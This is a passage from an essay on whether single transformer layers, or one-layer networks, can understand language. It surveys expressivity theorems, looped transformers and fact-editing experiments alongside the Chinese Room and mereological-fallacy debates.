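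Suppose a one-layer network solves the induction task. Alice and Bob can then use it to play the game. They build a string in which Alice's bits take every second place. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and ends the string with another question mark. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob's number is 2, the string is "0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?". The token after the earlier question mark is Alice's second bit, so the network's final output is the bit Bob needs.

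Bob can compute that output without seeing the whole string. At the last position, each head outputs a weighted average of contributions from all positions. In a one-layer network, the contribution and weight of each position depend only on the token there, its place in the string and the final question mark. Alice can therefore compute the weighted average of the contributions from her own positions and send it to Bob with their total weight. If her positions average 2 with a total weight of 3, and his average 6 with a total weight of 1, the head's output is $(3 \times 2 + 1 \times 6)/4 = 3$.

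In a real head, the average is a list of numbers. If the layer has $h$ heads, each head's list has $m$ numbers, and each number has $p$ bits, Alice's message needs at most $C \times h \times m \times p$ bits, where $C$ is a fixed constant. We already know that it needs at least $k$. The string has $n = 2k + 1$ tokens, so

$$hmp \ge \frac{k}{C} = \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

The size of the layer, measured this way, has to grow in proportion to the length of the string. A better feed-forward step doesn't help, because the proof allows that step to be any function. The limit is on how much information attention can bring to one position.

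The proof doesn't work for two layers. By the time the second layer runs, Alice's positions already contain information from Bob's, so she can no longer calculate her share alone. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't limit any layer of Llama 3 8B after the first. A two-layer network needs only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, with precision that grows as $\log n$.

A one-layer network with a layer the size of Llama's would have 32 heads, each outputting 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the total is $32 \times 128 \times 16 = 65{,}536$ bits. If $C$ were 1, the theorem would rule out success only on strings of more than 131,073 tokens, about the length of a novel. Sanford and colleagues don't specify $C$, but it is probably larger than 1, because Alice has to round her numbers to about three times the layer's own precision. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a single layer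 of this size solving the task for every string of a thousand tokens.

Training may not produce such a layer. Sanford and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Alberto Bietti and colleagues found it hard to train one-layer transformers on the task, although they could train two-layer ones.

### Limits with definite numbers

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, prove a similar limit without an unknown constant. Their task is to combine two facts. A prompt lists the mother of each of $n$ people and then the profession of each mother, and the question is what John's mother does for a living. A single attention layer with $H$ heads, each of which outputs $d$ numbers of $p$ bits, can't answer every such question if

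$$n \log_2 n > H(d+1)p$$

For a layer of Llama's dimensions, the right-hand side is $32 \times 129 \times 16 = 66{,}048$ bits if the intermediate sums also have 16 bits. The left-hand side exceeds this once $n$ is above about 5,300. With 10,000 people, the theorem implies that the layer is wrong at least 17% of the time, averaged over all possible lists and questions. This proves that a layer of a specific size fails at a specific task, though it isn't much of a limit on everyday conversation, because a prompt with 10,000 mothers and 10,000 professions is unusual.

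Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, found that a layer with $k$ attention heads and no feed-forward step can compute the parity of $k$ bits but not of $k + 1$, however wide or precise the layer is. Computing parity means deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s.

A single head cannot compute the parity of two bits. Its output would have to be positive for 01 and 10, and zero or negative for 00 and 11. The output is a sum divided by a positive total weight, so its sign depends only on the sum. Each bit contributes to that sum independently of the other. The sums for 00 and 11 therefore add up to the same total as the sums for 01 and 10, since both totals include each bit's contribution as a 0 and as a 1. The two totals are equal, so they cannot differ in sign as parity requires.

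With attention alone, Llama's 32 heads could therefore compute the parity of 32 bits but not 33. A layer that also has a feed-forward step could easily handle 33. One head can average the bits, which gives the number of 1s, and a few dozen feed-forward units can determine whether that number is odd or even. So a proof about attention alone may not apply to a complete layer, and anyone who cites such a proof against a single layer should check which parts it covers.

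### What another layer saves

Some of the newest results measure how much width a network would need to make up for a missing layer. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, studies plain feed-forward networks, which have no attention. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Safran counts the output step toward depth, so a network of depth 3 has two hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output step.

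For every depth $k$ of at least 2 and every number of inputs $d$ of at least 2, Safran constructs a function with values between 0 and 1. A network of depth $k + 1$ computes it exactly with a width of at most a constant times $d^4$. A network of depth $k$ gets it badly wrong if its width is no more than

$$\frac{2^d}{2d(k-1)}$$

With 50 inputs, a depth-3 network with $2^{50}/200$ (about 5.6 trillion) neurons in each hidden layer still has an average squared error of at least 1/24, half the error from answering 0.5 every time. At depth 4, a width of some multiple of 6.25 million is enough to get every answer right. With a single hidden layer ($k = 2$), a width of 11 trillion is still too small for the corresponding function.

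Safran's proof places $2^d$ tiny copies of a simpler function around the input space, arranged so that no flat surface cuts through more than $d$ of them. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a flat surface, so a narrow first layer leaves most copies uncut. On an uncut copy, every neuron in that layer is either always off or outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer could do the same work by itself. The network is effectively one layer shallower there, and the same argument then applies to the simpler function.

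However, the inputs in this construction lie exponentially far from zero. With 50 inputs and depth 3, the distance is at least 2 to the power of 250,000 times an unspecified constant. Shrinking the inputs to an ordinary size would make the function rise and fall exponentially steeply. Nobody has shown that language involves functions like this. Safran also cites an earlier result by Daniel Hsu and colleagues, which shows that one hidden layer of manageable width can approximate a function to any fixed accuracy if the function changes gently and its inputs are spread evenly over an ordinary range.

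Safran's second theorem, which doesn't involve the enormous distances, concerns a moderately steep function on inputs between −1 and 1. Computing this function exactly at depth 3 takes at least $2^{d-1}/d$ neurons in the first hidden layer, again about 11 trillion for 50 inputs, while a depth-4 network needs a width of only a constant times $d^4$. But the theorem doesn't rule out a much smaller depth-3 network that is nearly right everywhere.

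*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, November 2026) contains computer-checked proofs about depth-first search, a method for finding a route. The network receives a starting point, a goal and a list of one-way links between $N$ places. It follows links to places it hasn't visited, and when it reaches a dead end, it goes back a step and tries another link.

A one-layer transformer needs a size on the order of $N^2$ bits to do this when there are many links, where size again means heads × dimension × precision. With two layers, a size on the order of $N \log N$ bits per layer is enough. For 1,000 places, that is about 1,000,000 bits compared with 10,000, ignoring constant factors, which the theorems leave open. A single layer needs the larger size even to find the one link that leaves a given place. As in the induction task, this is because the prompt gives the start and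 end of each link as separate tokens. In the two-layer network, the first layer copies the start of each link to the position of its end. One head in the second layer then gives a high score to unvisited places that the current place links to, and another gives a lower score to the place to return to.

Ma and Sojoudi stress that they have proved a difference in the width a layer needs, not in the number of parameters or the running time. The two-layer network writes one place on the route per pass, using its own list of visited places to choose the next. With more layers, it can check further ahead before each move. A network with $k \geq 3$ layers can check for a route to the goal of up to $1 + 2^{k-3}$ links, which is five links for five layers and 129 for ten.

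Yu and colleagues compare how many parameters one and two layers need. Their network receives a list of points and must measure the pair that is most nearly opposite. Two layers can do this in stages, first finding the most nearly opposite partner for each point and then picking the best of those pairs. With 100 points and a single layer that has one head of dimension 6, reducing the error tenfold multiplies the minimum number of parameters by about 180 billion. With two layers, about ten times as many parameters are enough. But if the single layer has Llama's 32 heads of dimension 128, the same formula gives no such increase for 8,000 points, and the increase becomes severe only at around 50,000.

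Adding layers doesn't remove limits of this kind. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves that for any fixed number of layers, a network of limited size fails on some sufficiently long chain of facts. The bound is very weak in practice. For two layers of 65,536 bits, it takes effect only when the input size reaches $2^{4096}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

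### Wide enough for anything

A classical theorem also supports the single layer. A feed-forward network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like, if the layer is wide enough. When the input is a single number, each neuron adds one bend to a line, and a line with enough bends can follow any curve.

*Universal Approximation Theorem for a Single-Layer Transformer* (2025) proves a similar result for one attention step followed by one feed-forward step. *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation* (2025) proves one with only a single attention head preceded by a linear step.

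These theorems are consistent with the limits on the induction task because they fix the input length and desired accuracy and allow the layer to be as large as necessary, while the limits fix the layer's size and let the input grow. Similarly, Kozachinskiy (2024) points out in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* that with unlimited precision, attention could pack a whole string into the digits of one number, and a large enough output network could then compute anything from it. But Kozachinskiy proves that even with unlimited precision, combining two facts requires either the dimension or the output network to grow with the input.

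For inputs up to a fixed length, Llama 3 8B computes a continuous function on a bounded region. Some one-layer network therefore gives almost the same next-token probabilities for every such input. If understanding is reliable performance, and if Llama understands simple English sentences, then a single layer could in principle understand them too. Anyone who believes that one layer can't understand, whatever its size, must mean something else by "understand".

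The theorem doesn't give the width of the layer. One way to prove it is to divide the space of inputs into small regions and give each its own output. Ten inputs with ten divisions each make ten billion regions. Rajaraman and colleagues work out how many attention heads a single layer needs to compute functions that turn $n$ bits into a yes or no. A layer with $2^n$ heads can compute every such function, but almost all of them need at least $2^n/n^2$ heads, up to a constant factor. For 50 bits, $2^n/n^2$ is about 450 billion. Most of these functions have no pattern to exploit, but language has many, so this bound describes the worst case and isn't an estimate for English.

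A layer that stores an output for each region also resembles Block's lookup table, so it would probably fail a test of internal organisation. But the one-layer network that does clock arithmetic replaced thousands of stored sums with one method. So on a narrow subject, a single layer can perform well and also have the internal organisation the test looks for.

### Shallow networks that imitate deep ones

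Experiments suggest that shallow networks are sometimes only slightly less accurate than deep ones, or just as accurate. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2013) compared the two at recognising speech sounds and small images. Shallow networks trained directly on the labelled examples were less accurate than the deep ones. Shallow networks trained to imitate a deep network's outputs were as accurate as some of the deep models, in some cases with no more parameters than the network they imitated.

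The shallow networks had therefore been large enough, but ordinary training had failed to find the right weights. When a shallow network fails, the cause is sometimes a limit on what it can learn from a given kind of training rather than on what it can compute.

*Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016) repeated the image test with stronger deep networks and shallow imitators that had about the same number of parameters. This time the imitators performed clearly worse unless they had several convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across an image. Neither study tested language. Together they suggest that imitation can replace some depth on some tasks, and that it gets harder as the deep network gets better.

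### Running one layer many times

In the notation of Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, each pass through the shared layers of a looped transformer turns the current state $h_r$ into the next one:

$$h_{r+1} = F_\theta(h_r)$$

The weights $\theta$ stay the same and only the state changes. In the extreme case, $F$ can be a single layer, as in the Universal Transformer of 2018.

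A looped layer can compute things that the same layer can't compute in one pass. Suppose one layer contains both heads from the induction example. On the first pass, one head writes the notes, but the other has no notes to match against yet. On the second pass, the other head uses the notes to copy the answer. The layer would have to be built so that the other head's useless output on the first pass does no harm, but the second pass needs no new weights.

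The number of distinct layers is therefore a poor measure of how much computation a network does in sequence. *LoopCD* (2026) describes a looped language model called Huginn, which has two opening layers, four middle layers that normally run 32 times, and two closing layers.

| Network | Distinct layers | Layers run in sequence for each new token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 |
| A 12-layer block run twice | 12 | 24 |
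| Huginn | 8 | 132 |

The middle row comes from an experiment by Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues that Le and colleagues report. They compared a 12-layer block that runs twice with an ordinary network of 24 distinct layers, after training both on 250 billion tokens. The looped network did better on mathematical word problems, with an average score of 34.3 against 29.3. But it was worse at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token) of 7.90 against 7.40. Running a layer again seems to substitute well for a new layer when a problem has several steps, but less well when the network has to store many facts or phrases, perhaps because a second pass adds computation but no storage.

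Other recent results are also mixed. *Looped World Models* (2026) credits Ouro, a family of looped language models, with matching ordinary models two to three times their size. Le and colleagues report that one version of Ouro with 2.6 billion parameters improved from 71.6% to 86.0% on a test of competition mathematics when training rewarded every pass and not just the last. They also cite a study in which replacing distinct layers with four passes through shared ones made predictions worse.

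In theory, the advantage of looping grows with the length of the input, because the number of passes can grow too. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits of logic gates with transformers that have extra blank tokens as working space. If the number of passes grows with the logarithm of the input's length, or a power of that logarithm, the looped transformers can, without extra layers, compute the same things as circuits whose depth grows at that rate. The paper reports that looping makes it possible to recognise certain kinds of nested structure, of which matching brackets is the simplest example.

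### Writing the steps down

A language model also reuses its layers whenever it writes more than one token, because the program adds each new token to the text and runs the whole network again. To write a 500-token answer, Llama 3 8B runs its 32 layers 500 times, which makes $500 \times 32 = 16{,}000$ layers in sequence. Even a one-layer network would run its layer 500 times.

This is one reason that models do better on hard problems when they write out their reasoning. Peng and colleagues think that doing so could get round the limit they describe on combining two facts. Once the network has written that John's mother is Helen, it only has to look up what Helen does.

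However, written steps carry much less information than a looped layer passes to itself. A looped layer of Llama's width starts each additional pass with 4,096 numbers for every token, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Each token a one-layer network writes adds one choice out of 128,000 to the text, which is about 17 bits. If a later step needs anything else the network worked out at that position, the network has to compute it again.

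In an extended version of the induction task, the network uses the token it found to start another search, and repeats this $k$ times. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, prove that on the order of $\log k$ layers are enough, because each layer can double the length of the chains followed so far. A thousand lookups would take some multiple of ten layers. They also prove that a shallow transformer can't do the task efficiently by writing out its steps. Peng and colleagues find that a single layer may have to write a great many tokens when the chain of facts is long.

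Looping also produces a new version of the heap argument. Imagine a one-layer network that understands simple English sentences when its layer runs 32 times. An engineer removes one pass at a time until the layer doesn't run at all and only the two tables are used. This gives a row of 33 cases, as pruning Llama 3 8B did, and again no single step seems to make the difference. Unlike the pruned models, all 33 cases have the same weights, because the engineer deletes nothing.

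## Whether a part of a network can be said to understand

The proven limits on one-layer networks leave open whether an inner layer of a working model could understand anything. Suppose an engineer changes some weights in layer 15 of Llama 3 8B, and the model starts to output that Paris is in Italy. She concludes that layer 15 used to understand that Paris is in France. A sceptic answers that every layer, including layer 15, only multiplies and adds numbers, and that the model therefore understands nothing.

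The sceptic infers that the whole lacks an ability because every part lacks it. Logicians call this the fallacy of composition. A house, for example, keeps out the rain although no single brick does. The opposite mistake, the fallacy of division, is to infer that a part has an ability because the whole has it. The engineer makes this mistake if her only reason for saying that layer 15 understood where Paris is is that the model did and layer 15 is part of the model.

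Some properties carry over from the parts to the whole, as when a wall made entirely of red bricks is red. Others don't, since a wall can keep out the rain though no single brick can. The sceptic needs a reason to think that understanding is like redness in this respect. The engineer's evidence is her edit, so her case depends on what an edit shows.

### Leibniz's mill

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz gave an early version of the sceptic's argument in 1714, in a passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. He imagined enlarging a machine that thinks and feels until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts that push one another, and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception belongs to a substance without parts.

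A visitor to an enlarged Llama would find tables of weights and over seven billion multiplications for each token. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a visitor to an enlarged brain would at best see squirts of neurotransmitters. Yet people understand things, so either the view from inside is a poor guide to what the whole can do, or people understand by means of something besides their brains. Leibniz could accept the second option, but a sceptic who believes that brains are enough for human understanding can't, so she can't use Leibniz's mill argument against language models without also applying it to people.

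Whether the visitor finds an explanation also depends on what she wants explained. In the small network that does clock arithmetic, someone who knew trigonometry could find the rotations and explain why the network correctly answers sums it wasn't trained on. She wouldn't find an explanation of conscious experience there, but nobody has found a generally accepted one in the brain either.

### The man in the room

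Searle's Chinese Room is also partly an argument about parts and wholes. A man who knows no Chinese follows an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols, and his answers convince people outside that the room contains a Chinese speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in three steps:

1. If programs can produce understanding, then there is a program that makes any system running it understand Chinese.
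2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So programs can't produce understanding.

The man in Searle's Chinese room could be running Llama's program by hand. At one multiplication a second, he would need about 240 years for each token, but Searle's argument doesn't depend on speed.

Defenders of the systems reply grant that the man doesn't understand Chinese. But he is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer. The system also includes the rulebook, the stored data and the notes he makes, and the defenders hold that the whole system understands Chinese. If they are right, Searle has committed the fallacy of composition.

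Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and the data, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. He would then be the entire system but still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle added that the system couldn't understand either, because it would be "just part of him".

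This answer makes the system a part of the man, when before he was a part of it. Searle infers that the system doesn't understand Chinese because the man doesn't, which isn't a safe inference either. The philosopher Jack Copeland replies that modules in our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve one. Similarly, something in the man's head might understand Chinese even though he doesn't.

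David Cole and Ned Block compare the man who has memorised the system to a case of multiple personality. Cole points out that if someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't be Searle's or draw on his memories or beliefs. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, so his failure to understand them isn't evidence that nobody does.

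Searle thought it ridiculous that a man and some bits of paper could understand Chinese together when the man couldn't alone. He wrote in a letter, which Dennett quoted in The New York Review of Books, that paper adds nothing to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett thought Searle had misread the systems reply, which doesn't claim that the larger system gives the man new powers.

These replies show that Searle's inference fails, but not that the system understands. Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness can accept all of them and still doubt that a man with a rulebook creates a second conscious mind.

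### Many people, and neurons with minds of their own

Paul and Patricia Churchland objected in 1990 that a lone man with a rulebook is a poor model of a brain, in which many simple units work at the same time. They agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but attributed this to the kind of processing it does. They also rejected the inference that a whole can't understand if none of its parts do, since "no neuron in my brain understands English, although my whole brain does".

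Searle replied by imagining a gymnasium full of people who know no Chinese. Each follows a short set of instructions in English, and together they produce perfect Chinese. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he thought it obvious that neither the individuals nor the group understands Chinese. Nobody disputes the claim about the individuals. If Searle infers the claim about the group from it, he commits the fallacy of composition, and Copeland thinks the error is even more glaring here than in the original Chinese room argument. Otherwise, he is relying on intuition for the claim about the group.

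The intuition is older than Searle's argument. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The story's protagonist takes this as proof that a perfect simulation of thinking isn't thinking.

Cole devised an opposing case in which each of his neurons is conscious and aware of squirting neurotransmitters at its neighbours. These neurons would find it implausible that their activity could produce a mind that understands English, since none of them does. They would be wrong, because Cole understands English. Even if every neuron thought only in Chinese, he would still understand English and not Chinese. The case shows that the people in the gymnasium are badly placed to judge whether they jointly understand anything,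 but it doesn't show that they do.

We could adapt the gymnasium example to Llama by giving each of 32 people one layer to compute by hand. For each token, the woman with layer 15 would receive 4,096 numbers, multiply for about seven years and pass on her results. She would never learn that the numbers had anything to do with Paris. But we can't infer from her ignorance whether the whole network understands, or even whether layer 15 does, because she is only part of that layer, which consists of her work together with 218 million weights. Someone who thinks the layer understands can therefore apply the systems reply to the layer alone.

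### Whether the words make sense for a part

Max Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Peter Hacker, a philosopher, think it is a mistake even to ask whether a part of a thinking being understands. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they argue that a person thinks but her brain doesn't, just as an aeroplane flies but its engines don't, and a clock keeps time but the parts inside it don't. They consider "her brain thinks" meaningless, not false. They call the error the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the logic of parts and wholes. Smit and Hacker, in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, say the error leads to bad arguments but concede that it isn't strictly a fallacy, because applying a word to the wrong kind of thing isn't an argument.

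The relation between part and whole can't be the entire explanation, because a hand can hurt just as its owner can. Glock (2020), in *Minds, Brains, and Capacities*, therefore reconstructs the argument without it:

1. It makes sense to apply a psychological word to a thing only if the thing could meet the criteria for that word.
2. The criteria are human behaviour or behaviour that resembles it.
3. Neither the brain nor any part of it can behave like that.
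4. So it makes no sense to apply psychological words to the brain or its parts.

Searle objects that this confuses our evidence for a mental state with the state itself, since someone can be in pain and hide it. Glock answers that the argument allows for hidden pain and requires only that some behaviour would count as showing pain, because otherwise the word "pain" wouldn't mean what it does.

Layer 15 can't meet any ordinary criterion for understanding that Paris is in France. It only adds numbers to the residual stream, so it can't answer a question, correct a mistake or look puzzled. If an engineer applied the output table to the stream straight after layer 15 and read off an answer, the answer would come from a 16-layer network made of layers 0 to 15, not from layer 15 alone.

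On this view the whole model doesn't understand either. Bennett and Hacker say that computers don't literally remember or calculate, any more than filing cabinets remember or slide rules calculate. They count attributing these abilities to computers as a separate mistake from attributing them to parts of an animal, because a computer isn't part of an animal. Someone who thinks that Llama understands but its layers don't can still use their argument about parts if she accepts written conversation as behaviour sufficiently like ours, because Llama can then meet some of the criteria for understanding and layer 15 can't.

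The view does give parts an important role. Glock calls the brain the "vehicle" of thought, the physical thing that directly gives a person the ability to think. We run with our legs, although our legs don't run on their own. Similarly, the view would let us say that Llama answers questions about Paris partly by means of layer 15.

### Ever simpler clerks

Dennett thinks psychological words can apply to parts in a weaker sense, and that this helps explain how intelligence can come from machinery. *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (Gessell and De Brigard, 2018) quotes his account from the 1970s. A programmer first divides an intelligent system into a committee of "homunculi", or little people, each with its own task. She then divides each of these into less clever ones, until some only have to pick the larger of two numbers when told to. A machine can replace these.

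William Lycan, who also defends this approach, calls it homuncular functionalism. Figdor lists its rules in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*. The parts' abilities must differ from the ability they explain, be simpler than it, and keep getting simpler at each level until nothing intelligent remains. A theory that explained seeing by a little person watching a screen inside the head would break these rules, because we would still have to explain how the little person sees.

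To answer "Which country is Paris in?", a model might use one component to find the place in the question, another to work out that the question is about its country, and a third to supply "France". If layer 15 were the third component, Dennett could say that it "sort of" knows where Paris is. But a layer doesn't necessarily have only one job. Its attention heads and feed-forward units may do unrelated things, and a single job may use units in many layers. If supplying "France" is spread out in this way, Dennett's description would fit that group of units rather than any one layer.

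Bennett and Hacker complain that Dennett doesn't explain what "sort of" believing is. They say a brain is also "sort of" an ocean, since both are grey and wrinkled and have currents running through them. Dennett compares "sort of" believing to a small child's belief that her father is a doctor when she hardly knows what a doctor is. Bennett and Hacker reply that the child can at least say "In there" and point to her father's office when someone asks where the doctor is, and can go and look for the cat if she sees it run under the sofa. A part of the brain, they say, can't do anything of the kind.

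Glock presses the same point as a dilemma. If Dennett explains "sort of knows" with more psychological words, we have to ask what those words mean when applied to a part. If he means that a process in the part helps cause the whole person's knowledge, the claim is clear, but "sort of knows" is only shorthand for it. For layer 15, "sort of knows that Paris is in France" would mean that the layer's computation helps the model output that fact. An engineer may find the shorthand useful when deciding where to look for a fault, as long as she doesn't treat it as a discovery beyond the layer's causal role.

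Dennett has since changed his account of the brain. In 2017 he wrote that neurons are more enterprising than the obedient clerks he had imagined, and that the simplest machines are inside them. Gessell and De Brigard think this may mean that explanations that start from the whole person don't connect with those that start from neurons. Artificial networks avoid part of this problem, because their smallest operations are just additions and multiplications. But the jobs we would list for answering a question about Paris may still not correspond to layers.

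### Literal, technical and metaphorical uses

Carrie Figdor rejects the rule that parts must be stupider than wholes. Planets rotate and so do the nuclei of their atoms, and a piano string vibrates partly because its molecules do. Nobody thinks such explanations are empty just because they use the same word for the whole and its parts. Figdor says "rotates" causes no trouble because we are familiar with rotation from spinning tops and ballerinas, and because we have equations that help us tell what is rotating. She thinks mathematical models are starting to help us identify psychological abilities in the same way. One example is the drift-diffusion model, which describes how people and animals choose between two options.

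In her 2018 book *Pieces of Mind*, Figdor defends literalism, the view that "predicts" refers to the same ability when scientists apply it to a neuron as when they apply it to a child. The review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that this is a claim about what the word refers to, so it may still be false that neurons predict anything. In a blog post, *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, Figdor limits the view to living things for now, but adds that advances in artificial intelligence may make that limit temporary.

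If we extended literalism to networks, "layer 15 understands that Paris is in France" would make sense, and we would have to find out whether it is true. We have no equations for identifying understanding like the equations of motion we use to identify rotation. Even a good mathematical fit might not be enough to show that a layer understands. Glock objects that neurons can fit a model of prediction without predicting, just as planets fit Kepler's laws without deliberately following them. The same objection applies to a layer whose activity fits a model of remembering.

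Other writers prefer to treat such words as metaphors or technical terms. Glock accepts a metaphor if the writer specifies the similarity and it is close enough to support her explanation. He accepts a technical term if she defines it and keeps it distinct from the everyday one. In a transformer, for example, "attention" is a technical term for a way of weighting and combining numbers, and people can use it without believing that an attention head is interested in anything.

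In the post *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor objects that the technical reading usually treats the new meaning as a weaker version of the human one, for no reason except the habit of taking humans as the standard. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that two abilities can be similar without one being a lesser form of the other. That seems right for layers. If a layer stores a fact, we can describe that as a useful ability without calling it a faint kind of understanding.

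Even milder words such as "represent" are disputed. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* counts talk of "representations" in parts of the brain as another example of the mereological fallacy. Bennett and Hacker say that a brain contains information only as a tree trunk does. A scientist can work out a tree's age from its rings, but it doesn't follow that anything encoded the age there. The same caution applies to probes, which may detect information that the network never uses. But researchers can also alter the network's activations and see whether its answers change accordingly, whereas altering a tree's rings would not change its age.

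### Where a fact sits in a network

The best evidence for the engineer's view of layer 15 comes from experiments that locate or edit facts. Before Kevin Meng and colleagues made their edits in 2022, they looked for where a fact seems to enter the computation. They gave GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added random noise to the embeddings for "The Space Needle", which made the model much less likely to continue with "Seattle". Then they restored the original internal state at one token and one layer at a time, to see which restorations brought back "Seattle".

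Restoring a middle layer at the last token of the name was often effective, and the feed-forward steps there seemed to matter most. The researchers then made each edit in a single layer's feed-forward step. The success of these edits could be taken to show that the fact was in that layer.

Peter Hase and colleagues tested this inference in 2023. They compared how strongly restoring a layer recovered a fact with how well editing that layer changed it, and found almost no relation between the two. The engineer's edit therefore shows that changing layer 15 is enough to change the answer, but not that layer 15 held the fact beforehand.

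Other experiments suggest that recalling a fact takes several layers. Mor Geva and colleagues found in 2023 that early feed-forward steps add many attributes to the representation of a sentence's subject. Information about which attribute would complete the sentence then reaches the last token. Attention heads in later layers use this information to extract the right attribute from the subject's representation.

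A 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku combines two facts to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They built a substitute for the model's feed-forward steps out of features that people can interpret more easily, and traced which features influenced which. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to raise the score for "Austin". Another path led from Dallas to Austin without going through Texas.

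To check the account, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and inserted the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses a representation of the state to find the capital, because replacing that representation changed the answer to the new state's capital.

The study doesn't assign either fact to a layer. Each feature in the substitute reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to every later feed-forward step, and the researchers grouped related features even when they came from different layers. The substitute may not work exactly as the original does, and the researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

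### Layer 15 and Paris

We can trace what layer 15 might do when Llama completes "Paris is in the country of". Suppose for simplicity that the residual stream has only three numbers for each token. The first is high for Paris, the second for France, and the third when a country's name should come next. Before layer 15, the stream is (1, 0, 0) at "Paris" and (0, 0, 1) at "of".

The feed-forward step of layer 15 responds to Paris by adding (0, 1, 0), so the stream at "Paris" becomes (1, 1, 0). At layer 20, an attention head at "of" attends to "Paris" and copies its second number, which makes the stream at "of" (0, 1, 1). The output table scores "France" by adding the second and third numbers, and scores every other country by the third number alone. "France" gets 2 and "Italy" gets 1, so the model outputs "France".

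If the engineer removes the head in layer 20, layer 15 still adds the same numbers at "Paris", but the stream at "of" stays at (0, 0, 1), so "France" and "Italy" both score 1. The model can no longer determine which country Paris is in, although layer 15 has not changed.

The engineer could also move layer 15 into another network, where later layers treat a high second number as a sign that the text is about rivers. The layer would still add (0, 1, 0), but this would no longer have anything to do with France. The meaning of the layer's output depends on how the rest of the network uses it. Similarly, an encyclopedia page stores a fact only for readers who know the language. We still say that the page stores the fact, but not that it understands it.

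The real network is much messier. Features are directions across many numbers, several layers may add information about France, and earlier layers may have added it before layer 15 runs. Later layers usually have work left to do as well. In the multiple-choice tests that Shi and colleagues ran on Llama3-8B, the correct option didn't move ahead until layer 18. To find out what layer 15 does, the engineer would have to test several weaker statements:

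| Statement | What would support it | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 15 contributes to the answer "France" | Removing what the layer adds makes "France" less likely | Whether it contributes anything specific to Paris |
| Layer 15 adds information that Paris is in France | A probe can read "France" from the stream after the layer but not before it | Whether later layers use the information |
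| The network represents Paris as being in France | Replacing "France" with "Italy" in the stream changes related answers to match | Which layers put the information there |
| Layer 15 stores the fact | Removing one link in the layer's weights destroys this fact in every wording and leaves others intact | Whether the link works without the other layers |

"Contributes to" is the easiest statement to establish, and often the least informative. The embedding table contributes to every answer the model gives, including "France". Experiments like the one on Dallas and Austin give good support for "represents", but only for the network or for features spread over several layers. "Stores" may be true of layer 15 for some facts, but the editing results can't establish it. A fact may also have several copies, in which case removing one would change very little.

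"Understands" requires more than any of these. Someone who understands that Paris is in France can use the fact to infer that Paris is in Europe, deny that it is in Peru, and work out which country's trains she will need. If Llama can do these things, it does them with many layers. So if understanding means reliable performance, it belongs to the network rather than to a single layer. If understanding means having the right internal organisation, layer 15 may supply one connection, such as the link from Paris to France, but it lacks the rest of that organisation.

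If understanding requires rule-like knowledge, the layer may contain the common cause of the model's answers about Paris. The knowledge still belongs to the system that receives the questions and answers them. None of these experiments tests whether the layer or the network consciously grasps anything. A definition of "understands" that requires only a link from Paris to France would also apply to a line in a printed list of capitals.

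Part of another network might still qualify. The one-layer network that adds modulo 113 solves new sums and has an orderly method that causes its answers, so it understands this kind of addition if understanding means either of those things. An engineer could build a copy of it into one layer of a much larger model, using spare attention heads and feed-forward units. The earlier layers would only supply the two numbers, and the later layers would only write out the result. That part of the layer would do all the adding, so anyone who says the small network understands addition would need a reason to deny that the copy does too.

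## Counting the understanders inside one network

An adding circuit is a small part of the model that contains it, but pruning raises the same question about very large parts. Suppose Llama 3 8B understands simple English sentences and still does after an engineer deletes layer 20. The other 31 layers were already in the original model with the same weights, so the original seems to have contained two things that understood, the full model and the full model minus layer 20.

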